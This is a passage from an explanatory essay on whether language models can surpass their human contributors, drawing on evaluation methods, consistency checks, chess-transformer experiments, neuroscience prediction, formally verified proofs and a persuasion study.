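| Forecasts | The event, when it happens | Smaller errors than any contributor's on the same questions |
| Research ideas | An experiment, when someone runs it | Ideas that work better than the contributors' ideas |
| Expert questions | The opinion of specialists | Specialists who come to accept that the model was right and they were wrong |
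| Matters of taste | Readers' preferences | Readers who prefer the model's work to each contributor's without knowing who wrote it |

Two tasks in the same subject can belong in different places in the table. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the need for a human-like judge depends on the evaluation procedure. In mathematics, a short numerical answer can be checked exactly with little effort, while a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader.

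Exact checks let an examiner test a model on problems the examiner cannot solve. For example, the person who writes Yudkowsky's list of prime products knows every answer without being able to factor such numbers. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) builds on a more general test of this type, the C-test, whose items come from algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can produce a given sequence. The theory also sets each item's difficulty, whereas the usual method rates an item by who has solved it and so cannot rate one that nobody has solved.

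Even an exact check can mislead. A proof checker confirms the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the theorem they had in mind, and software tests cover only the cases their writer thought of. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that formal tools still depend on people who understand them and specify the problem well. A problem may also be open because few people have tried it. *UQ* (2025) tests models on unsolved questions and uses other models to examine the answers. One of its prompts has the judge first work out at least a partial solution and compare the answer with it, which helps little if the judge cannot solve the problem.

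Forecasts can be scored clearly, but only once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but the model may have read the outcomes during training. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues add in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one just because its training data end earlier. Some outcomes can never be observed. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect would reoffend if the suspect is jailed because of it.

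Expert ratings of a research idea can change substantially once the idea is tested. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or a language model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers' effectiveness ratings for the model's ideas fell from 6.00 before the experiments to 4.13 afterwards, while those for the experts' ideas hardly changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. Reviewers who saw only the proposals would have favored the model's ideas, but that lead disappeared after the experiments.

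An experiment still involves human judgement, since reviewers also rated the finished projects. It also takes a lot of work, roughly 94 to 113 hours per idea in this study, and a good idea can fail if someone carries it out badly.

### Judges who know less than the model

When no experiment or event will settle a question, the natural standard is expert consensus. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes automated judges of political content that match expert consensus about as well as experts match one another. Such judges can be useful, but they cannot detect skill above the consensus. If the consensus is right on 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, a model that is always right will score 90 percent when graded against it, lower than the 100 percent earned by a model that copies the consensus.

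Experts could instead check answers without a key, though they might delegate hard questions to models. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested models as judges on 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials, with correct values computed from 45,441 experimental records. When the judges could not see those values, agreement for the most advanced ones fell to a kappa of 0.557, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving them passages of relevant evidence raised it only to 0.576. Some smaller judges gave first place to models that answered from memory and made things up.

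Marro and colleagues propose a way for a weaker judge to evaluate answers. Other models look for a specific error in an answer, such as a counterexample or an invalid step, and the judge decides only whether that error is real. The answer counts as correct as long as no such criticism succeeds.

They tried this in mathematics with eight models, which wrote 352 questions and answered one another's. When a panel of models disagreed about an alleged error, people with advanced degrees decided. Marro and colleagues then estimated the strength of each model with a formula of the same kind as the Elo formula:

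P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ))

Here β is the strength of the model that answers and θ is the difficulty of the question. The method estimates both from the outcomes, much as a chess rating comes from game results without a list of correct moves. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with rankings from three mathematics competitions. The ranking hardly changed when a model replaced the human judges, even when that model was GPT-3.5, which was by far the weakest at answering the questions.

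This is good evidence that, in mathematics, a judge can rank systems stronger than itself, but weaker evidence that the surviving answers are correct. Of the pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2 percent contradicted each other. The figure was at most 0.4 percent for pairs from the strongest models, and Marro and colleagues suggest that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. But strong models may also agree because they make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests.

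The rules also work against the kind of skill at issue here, because an answer loses if the judge cannot verify it in the time available. A correct proof that is too hard to follow can therefore count as a failure. The ranking also covers only models, so it cannot show that one of them exceeds every contributor unless the strongest human mathematicians compete too.

### Judges who prefer the familiar

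Marro and colleagues warn against using their method for creative writing, where a judge can seldom point to a specific error. Readers' preferences are the obvious substitute, but they may not identify a best contributor for the model to beat. Suppose one reader ranks three poets A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no poet is best. A model's poem could still beat each poet's in a vote, but the result would reflect these readers' preferences, and other readers might reverse it.

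Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text also distorts preferences. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that ten annotators preferred human-written text in about half the cases. They favoured it when they could tell a person had written it, and otherwise tended to favour the machine's version.

A bigger problem is that judges tend to prefer familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that attributes the narrow range of models' writing partly to this preference in human raters. Model judges seem to have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes evidence that they appear to prefer their own writing because they prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

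Such a bias could produce a false case of transcendence, because a judge who likes typical text may rate a model's low-temperature output above every contributor's work even if it is no better in any other respect. The ChessFormer results do not have this problem, since Stockfish's evaluation of a move does not depend on how common the move is. The preference for typical text is partly justified, though. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites findings that improbable text is often defective and that quality falls among both the most and the least predictable texts.

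The same bias can hide real skill, because original ideas are unfamiliar. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. A panel of language model judges could miss the work that would support the novelty claim.

### Consistency checks

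Fluri and colleagues developed a way to find errors without knowing any correct answer. They look for questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation. If the inputs x₁ to xₙ satisfy a condition P, the true answers must satisfy a condition Q, and so should the answers of a model f:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

One of their examples comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela put the chance at 0. A player's best move should not change the evaluation much, so a beginner can tell that Leela was badly wrong either before or after the move, without knowing who was winning.

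Such contradictions were rare. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 pawnless positions, which can be rotated or mirrored without affecting the game. Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent of cases. A targeted search found up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling.

The language models of 2023 contradicted themselves more often. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80 percent or more than 120 percent in 10.9 percent of the pairs. In a test of bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse. We can tell that something is wrong in those cases without knowing the right decision.

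Passing such checks proves much less than failing them. A program that calls every chess position a draw passes all the chess checks, since its evaluation never changes. A forecaster who gives every event in a novel about 2028 a probability of 1 can be perfectly consistent and wrong about nearly everything. The annotators who guessed the bloggers' gender never contradicted themselves, but they were right only 60 percent of the time. Failing a check also doesn't rule out superhuman skill, because Leela fails some of them.

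Errors that many people share are the hardest case for a text predictor. If a model has learned a popular misconception and everything that people infer from it, its answers may be consistent with one another even though they are wrong. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) makes the related point that a model cannot find its consistent errors by checking itself.

Consistency can still be a useful clue. Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, the guaranteed profit is

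V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues compared several such measures with the Brier scores of a range of forecasters. The best check was whether the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both. Violations correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction platforms and at 0.71 on questions from news articles. The check on opposites did much worse, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

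The difference makes sense, because a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the check on opposites but fails the one on conditional probabilities, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions made them more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A consistency score is therefore weaker evidence of a model's skill once someone has optimized the model for it.

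*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proposes a related test for AI systems that analyse scientific data, in which the examiner edits the data but not the question. The answer should stay the same if the edit is irrelevant, change if the data now support a different answer, and change or come with a warning if the data no longer support any answer. A system that repeats what its contributors believed would fail when the edited data contradict those beliefs. Unlike a pure consistency check, this test requires a known way to compute the right answer from the data. It can therefore show that a system follows evidence, but it cannot score a conclusion that nobody knows how to derive.

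## How much depends on chess having few moves and fixed rules?

Chess has few moves and a standard way to write them, which makes votes easy to count. Its fixed rules also let researchers set up positions unlike any in the training data and see at once whether a model still plays legally.

### Many positions, few moves

A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves to choose from. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 1,968 possible outputs, enough to cover every possible move. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and an answer takes many steps. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a chess move and a justification of at most three sentences.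 Its correctly formatted answers had a median length of 119 tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, although nearly all of them are gibberish.

However, chess has roughly 10^43 legal positions, and if each side makes 40 moves with 30 options each time, about 10^118 different games are possible. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games in which both sides chose among an engine's three best moves, then looked up each position in a database of 2.7 million games by strong players. The database contained most of the early positions, but the share it contained fell quickly and was lowest around move 30.

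Most middlegame positions were new to the ChessFormers, so the models had no actual group of voters to follow in them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory instead assumes every contributor chooses a move in every position. Most questions that people ask a language model are also new to it, so the size of the input space is not a good reason to reject the comparison with chess, and the difference in outputs is a better one.

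### Lowering the temperature on text

Software applies temperature to one token at a time. A ChessFormer's tokens are single characters, so even in this model, a low temperature favors the most probable next character rather than the most probable whole move. Suppose 40 percent of players would choose e4 and 20 percent would choose each of three knight moves. Knight moves start with N in chess notation, so the first character has a 60 percent probability of being N. At a temperature near 0, the model writes N and then has to complete a knight move, although e4 was the most popular choice. Chess moves are only a few characters long, which limits this distortion, but prose answers are much longer and can begin in many ways.

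Suppose someone asks a model how long a goldfish can remember things. The popular wrong answer has a fixed wording, "three seconds". The right answer, that it can remember for months, has many. Say that the model gives "three seconds" a probability of 25 percent, each of 20 phrasings of the right answer 3 percent, and each of 15 other wrong answers 1 percent. If software could apply temperature to whole answers, the probabilities would change as follows:

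| Temperature | Right answer, all phrasings | "Three seconds" | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.8 | 52.7% | 37.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 22.0% | 76.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The model starts out right more often than not, and lowering the temperature makes it wrong every time.

With real token-by-token sampling, the result depends on where the phrasings diverge. If the right answers begin with different words, such as "for", "several", "months" and "at", then "three" can be the most probable first word, which leads to the wrong answer. If the question asks for one word, "seconds" or "months", the right answer's whole 60 percent falls on a single token, making it easily the most probable. The same mixture of beliefs in the training data can therefore lead to opposite answers, depending on the wording of the question.

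*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem in multiple-choice tests, where researchers often take the most probable option as the model's answer. If the right option is "computer", some of the model's probability may go to "PC", which is not on the list. The paper's remedy adjusts each option's score for how likely the option is in that kind of task regardless of the question, so that common phrases have no advantage. This improved results for all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models tested.

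*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition cannot change the model's choice if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. The goldfish question does not meet this condition. When the list contains "three seconds" and one phrasing of the right answer, the gap is 22 percentage points, but the strings outside the list have 72 percent of the probability.

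A milder version of this problem occurs in chess. Players who understand a position may choose different sound moves, so a popular blunder can end up as the most common choice. The problem is milder because a position has only about 30 moves, while an idea in prose can be phrased in thousands of ways.

### Voting on answers instead of words

The quantity that matters is the total probability of all the texts that give the same answer:

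P(a | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every text s whose final answer is a

There are far too many texts to add up, but sampling can estimate the total. A method called self-consistency samples many complete responses at an ordinary temperature, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. With 40 responses to the goldfish question, it would return the right answer about 99 percent of the time.

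Sampling many answers and choosing the most common one is closer to what a low temperature does in chess than lowering the temperature on text is. If the model accurately predicts the people who wrote its training text, the samples work like a poll of those people, and the method counts their opinions rather than their phrases. Voting does not correct errors that those people share.

Self-consistency works only if someone can tell which answers match. This is simple for numbers, names and multiple-choice letters. Two solutions to a maths problem may have almost no sentences in common and still both end in 42. For the goldfish question, a person or another model has to decide whether "for months" and "at least five months" are the same answer. If a strict judge counts each stated length of time separately, "three seconds" could become the most common answer again.

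Voting is even harder with longer answers, because 40 legal opinions or short stories might all differ. One could divide them into claims and vote on each, but the winning claims may not fit together. For example, two treatment plans can each be sound, but combining their most popular parts could pair two drugs that nobody should take together. So voting works best on questions with short, definite answers, which are often the easiest to score.

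### The experiment on reading comprehension

For their test of language models on Wikipedia passages, Zhang and colleagues used a set of questions called SQuAD 2.0. They scored the models' answers at each temperature in three ways:

- Exact match requires the same words as the reference answer.
- F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Roman law" and the model writes "ancient Roman law", two of its three words are right and no reference word is missing, which gives a score of 0.8.
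- Semantic match relies on another language model, Llama 3.1, to judge whether the two answers mean the same.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the better scores at low temperatures support their chess findings and show that the mechanism works in other domains.

Low temperatures helped with short factual answers, but the experiment is no evidence of transcendence, because nobody knows how the people who wrote the models' training text would have scored on these questions. A model could improve each time the temperature is lowered and still do worse than most of those people.

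The improvement may not come from averaging out people's errors either, because a low temperature also suppresses the model's own errors. If a model has a 0.5 percent chance at each token of choosing a word that ruins the answer, only 22 percent of its 300-token answers will avoid such an error, even if the people who wrote its training text never make it.

Chess provides evidence that this effect can be large. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter network to predict the moves in 16 million human games from Lichess, then had it play against an opponent that moved at random. The network made an illegal move in 24.6 percent of games when it sampled from its four most probable tokens, but in only 10.7 percent when it always chose the most probable one, which removed the randomness from its choices. It cannot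 have copied these errors from the human games, because Lichess does not allow illegal moves.

SQuAD is also an unusually easy text task for testing temperature. The reference answer is a phrase from the passage, so the model can copy it and is less likely to split the right answer's probability among many phrasings. The experiment therefore avoids much of the difference between text and chess moves. Open questions without a passage would be a harder test.

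### Positions unlike the training data

Mészáros and colleagues tested whether a network can apply the rules of chess in positions that could not have appeared in its training data. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 525 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. They first removed all positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. The network received a description of the board and could output illegal moves.

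| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than a chess set has | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 4 white rooks and 15 white knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

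The network had clearly learned more than a list of positions. It had never seen three queens on one side, but each moves as a single queen does, and the network nearly always moved them legally. The quality of its moves seems to have declined more than their legality. The last column exaggerates this decline, because many moves can be equally good in an opening or with an overwhelming advantage. In the puzzles, where only one move is good, the network did almost as well with the excluded piece combinations as with ordinary ones.

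Full games give a better idea of how well its strategy adapted. In tournaments against the five weakest levels of Stockfish, the network scored 61 percent in standard chess and 36 percent in Chess960. It scored 15 percent in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It played Horde badly even though 96 percent of its moves there were legal.

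This network learned from an engine rather than from people, and it received the board position as input. The network that Balogh and Jelasity trained is closer to a ChessFormer, because it learned from human games and had to infer the position from the list of moves. On ordinary games, such networks made legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time when trained on the largest datasets.

Balogh and Jelasity then looked for games that would make the networks fail. Their program played White and chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each game began either with moves from the training data or with random legal moves. The figures below show how often the network trained on human games made at least one illegal move.

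| Start of the game | Against random moves | Against the program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from the training data | 10.7% | About 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

These figures are per game, so they are closer to those of Mészáros and colleagues than they seem. A network that makes 50 moves per game and plays at least one illegal move in half of its games has an error rate of only about 1.4 percent per move. Still, the rules are the same after 60 random moves as after none, so a network that had fully learned them would not make more errors.

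Chess-GPT's weak play after random openings may partly have been an imitation of weak players. But weak players on Lichess don't make illegal moves, so imitation cannot explain the illegal moves that Balogh and Jelasity found. A model probably plays worse in unfamiliar positions partly because it doesn't use all its skill and partly because it has less skill there.

Another of their attacks tried to confuse the network's internal picture of the board. It rarely worked, and when it did, four out of five of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board that a probe recovered from the network's last layer. In most of these cases, then, the network made an illegal move even though the information that should have ruled it out was present. Karvonen's edits did affect his networks' moves, perhaps because he changed other layers.

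General language models suggest illegal moves more often in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues tested several models on three types of position, with 500 of each: openings that strong players had reached at least 1,000 times, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with each side's king and up to ten other pieces on random squares. With as little reasoning as its settings allowed, Gemini 3 Flash suggested an illegal move in 0.2 percent of the familiar openings, 8.2 percent of the positions after random moves and 51.6 percent of the random boards. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 percent. Claude often ran into a length limit on the random boards, and excluding those answers lowers its rate there to 54.3 percent.

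The quality of the moves fell too, though random boards may be harder to play. Pleiss and colleagues measured quality in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value) and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Even for the engine Leela Chess Zero, the average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns depending on the type of position. But Leela made no illegal moves, and checking whether a move is legal does not require skill at chess.

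Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's average loss on random boards from roughly 850 centipawns per move to 299. Pleiss and colleagues emphasize that the loss fell by a larger percentage in familiar openings, 77 percent compared with 65 percent, and that GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on the random boards. They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, which seems too strong, because it is hard to explain by memory alone how the model removed almost two thirds of its loss on boards it had almost certainly never seen. Even with reasoning, however, GPT-5 still lost about the value of a knight or bishop per move on those boards.

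In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) changed the training data instead of the rules, training several versions of KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, and testing them on checkmate puzzles. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found the right move 81.7 percent of the time and made legal moves 98.5 percent of the time. For a version trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games against weaker versions of itself, the figures were 2.2 and 28.3 percent, respectively. The puzzle-trained version also outscored ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which found the right move 27.9 percent of the time.

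Tang interprets this as evidence that high puzzle scores come from matching patterns rather than understanding chess. The comparison with ChessGPT supports a weaker conclusion, that a small network can score well on puzzles after enough training on similar ones. The comparison between the two KinGPT versions is less informative because one had 244 times as many positions to learn from. The other must have been trained on its small set thousands of times over, which encourages memorization.

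Tang also gave RedPajama, a general language model, up to ten attempts at each puzzle position, while a program rejected illegal or weak moves and listed the legal alternatives. Accuracy rose from 1.2 percent, with one attempt and no checking, to 21.2 percent. Picking ten different moves at random from a list of 30 would find a single right one a third of the time, so the gain doesn't reveal much hidden skill. The method needs a short list of options and a way to recognize the right one, and an open-ended question in medicine or law usually has neither.

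### Questions that nobody in the data has answered

People most want superhuman answers to questions that the training text does not settle, such as whether a new drug is safe or a conjecture is true. When many people have already answered a question, a model can learn the distribution of their answers, and a vote can remove some of their errors. For a new question, the model has to infer that distribution from related cases. The ChessFormer results show that this can work when the new case closely resembles the old ones, as most middlegames do. The tests on unusual positions suggest that it becomes less reliable as the resemblance weakens.

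No comparable measure exists for how unfamiliar a question in ordinary language is. Language models learn from far more varied data than chess networks do, so fewer questions may be foreign to them. A question may also be new only in how it combines familiar parts, like a board with three queens. Written reasoning can help by breaking an unfamiliar problem into steps that resemble the training text, which may partly explain why it helped GPT-5 on random boards.

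The difference between legal and good moves probably corresponds to the difference between fluent writing and good content. Nearly everything in the training text is grammatical and follows the conventions of its genre, just as every recorded game follows the rules of chess. If language models generalize as the network of Mészáros and colleagues did, their answers to unfamiliar questions will stay fluent while the quality of the content declines. In chess, an engine can measure the decline and an illegal move often reveals it, but a fluent answer to an unsettled question has no similar sign that its content is poor.

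A model may still match or outperform its contributors on unfamiliar questions, because people also do worse when their experience no longer applies. Playing people and bots on Lichess, the network of Mészáros and colleagues earned similar ratings in Chess960 (1571) and standard chess (1550). They suggest that people, too, rely heavily on memorized openings. The opponents differed between the two games, so this is only weak evidence. Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players, but they argue that a person who knows the rules can find a legal move on any board. To learn whether pooling still helps in unfamiliar positions, researchers would have to test a model on the same positions as the players it learned from.

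## What have language models shown beyond the people who wrote their data?

Language models have beaten people at several tasks, and experts at some of them. A result is more informative about text predictors if the model learned by prediction alone, its best contributors' performance on the same task is known, the task has a ground truth, and the model beats a vote among its contributors. The ChessFormer with a cap of 1000 meets the first three conditions but probably not the fourth, since a vote is the leading explanation of its gain. None of the main results from language clearly meets all four.

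| Result | Prediction training alone? | Contributors' best level known? | Ground truth? | Better than a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the next token | Yes | Partly, from volunteers | Yes, the actual text | Probably, judging by a pool of 50 people |
| Predicting neuroscience results | Yes, for the base models | Partly, from 171 experts | Yes, the published finding | Unknown |
| Proving open conjectures | No | Yes, nobody had a proof | Yes, though some checks are incomplete | Yes |
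| Persuading people in text chats | No | Partly, from champions and professionals | Yes, for measured changes in attitudes and donations | Unknown |
| Solving test problems within many attempts | Yes, for the base models | People have solved these problems | Yes | Not compared |

### Guessing the next token

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people used a website to guess passages of web text one token at a time, seeing the true token after each guess. They got 29 percent of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56 percent right on the same data, and a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

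Some of the gap comes from how software splits text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, although that filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Top guesses don't measure the full set of probabilities that training rewards, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people therefore compared two candidate tokens at a time, one from the real text and one from a small model. If r(x, y) is how many times more likely a person finds x than y, the probability that the person gives the true token y is

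h(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y)

because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one. Sampling the likelier tokens makes it possible to estimate the sum from a few comparisons. By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Shlegeris and colleagues warn that some of the difference probably reflects how bad people are at stating calibrated probabilities.

Pooling people's guesses doesn't seem to make them as accurate as a language model's. In an earlier study, a group of 50 people together correctly predicted the next word of a podcast 28 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for GPT-2.

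These models were already superhuman at prediction, but that isn't transcendence, because the people who wrote the text were reporting news or making an argument, not predicting text. GPT-2 beat people at prediction but wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread probability correctly over all the plausible ones, using details that no reader cares about. One passage on their website began with "Buy Photo", left over from a newspaper's web page, and the same words appeared again after the caption. Knowing that such leftovers recur improves a model's predictions without helping it write a better article.

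In chess, too, predicting moves well is different from playing well. A model could predict the moves of 1000-rated players better than any grandmaster and still play like a 1000-rated player when sampled at a temperature of 1.

Memory may also explain much of the models' lead in this comparison. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may win because they store more general knowledge than people, and adds that a model can predict the next token well and still plan poorly.

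### Predicting what an experiment will find

Researchers have since run a test close to Yudkowsky's example of predicting a paper's results section. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) used abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For 200 of them, neuroscientists wrote a second version with a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task in the test, called BrainBench, is to identify the original version.

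A model answers by assigning a probability to each token of both versions. Its choice is the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

where t is the number of tokens. Guessing would be right half the time. The models averaged 81.4 percent and the 171 human experts 63.4 percent. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for the item raised the human figure to 66.2 percent.

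The evidence that prediction training produced the skill is stronger for this result than for any other here. Base models did better than versions with further training for conversation. More prediction training on neuroscience papers improved one model by another 3 percent. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on only neuroscience literature, and it too beat the experts. They knew whose work that model had learned from, as with the ChessFormers. The two versions of each abstract also share most of their wording, so the many possible phrasings of an answer affect the result much less than they do with ordinary questions.

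The models probably hadn't memorized the answers. A standard test for memorized text flagged the Gettysburg Address but not the BrainBench items, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. Most of their advantage seems to come from relating the result to the background and methods, because they did much worse when given only the altered sentences. If they had mainly been detecting slightly odd wording introduced by the rewriting, those sentences should have been enough.

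The models were compared with individual experts, so it is unclear whether they would beat a vote of experts. If eleven experts were each right 63.4 percent of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right 82.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the average model. Real experts would gain less from voting because some findings surprise nearly everyone in the field.

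The models may have done more than reproduce expert opinion. Items that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and experts was only 0.15. The low correlation with experts is weak evidence, because noise in the human averages would reduce it. But a model that had mainly learned what neuroscientists expect should have found the same items hard as they did.

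The skill also doesn't seem to depend on copying scientists' reasoning. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order did equally well on BrainBench. This bears on Christiano's question of whether a model's ability consists of human reasoning steps. The model writes no reasoning in this task, and a model that reads backwards can hardly be following an author's argument from premise to conclusion.

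Luo and colleagues think the models combine many noisy but related findings. This would pool evidence instead of opinions and could produce predictions that no single contributor would make. It falls short of the novelty claim because a group of experts with enough time to read the same papers might do as well. Choosing between two given results is also much easier than proposing one.

The consistency experiments of Paleka and colleagues compare model forecasters with one another, so they do not show whether a text predictor forecasts public events better than the people it learned from, let alone better than those people's combined forecast. A test of that question might complement BrainBench, since forecasting platforms publish combined forecasts that could serve as the vote.

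### Proofs that nobody had written

In mathematics, language models have gone beyond anything in their training text. Most of the evidence dates from autumn 2026 and relies on Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

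Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven "Millennium" problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

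The proof was also a joint effort. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered those steps.

The other claims are in different states of verification:

- In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, the company announced that an internal system had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. A Cambridge team later found that the Lean proof does not match the written one, as the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two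 different proofs.
- Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted their own Navier–Stokes paper on 20 November, for a fluid that nothing pushes from outside. It depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when they posted it.
- OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, and the result leaves the second half of that Millennium problem open.
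- On 26 October, OpenAI released the output behind two further claims, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so that experts could start to study them.

The Riemann proof alone shows that a language model can contribute mathematics that the experts did not have. A vote among mathematicians could not have produced it, because none of them had a proof.

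It is less clear whether these proofs meet the novelty claim, which also requires that the contributors could not have produced them by dividing the work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have solved it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did a large amount of expert work but did not supply an idea that humans could not have reached.

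### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or a model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after conversations about something unrelated.

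The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI's.

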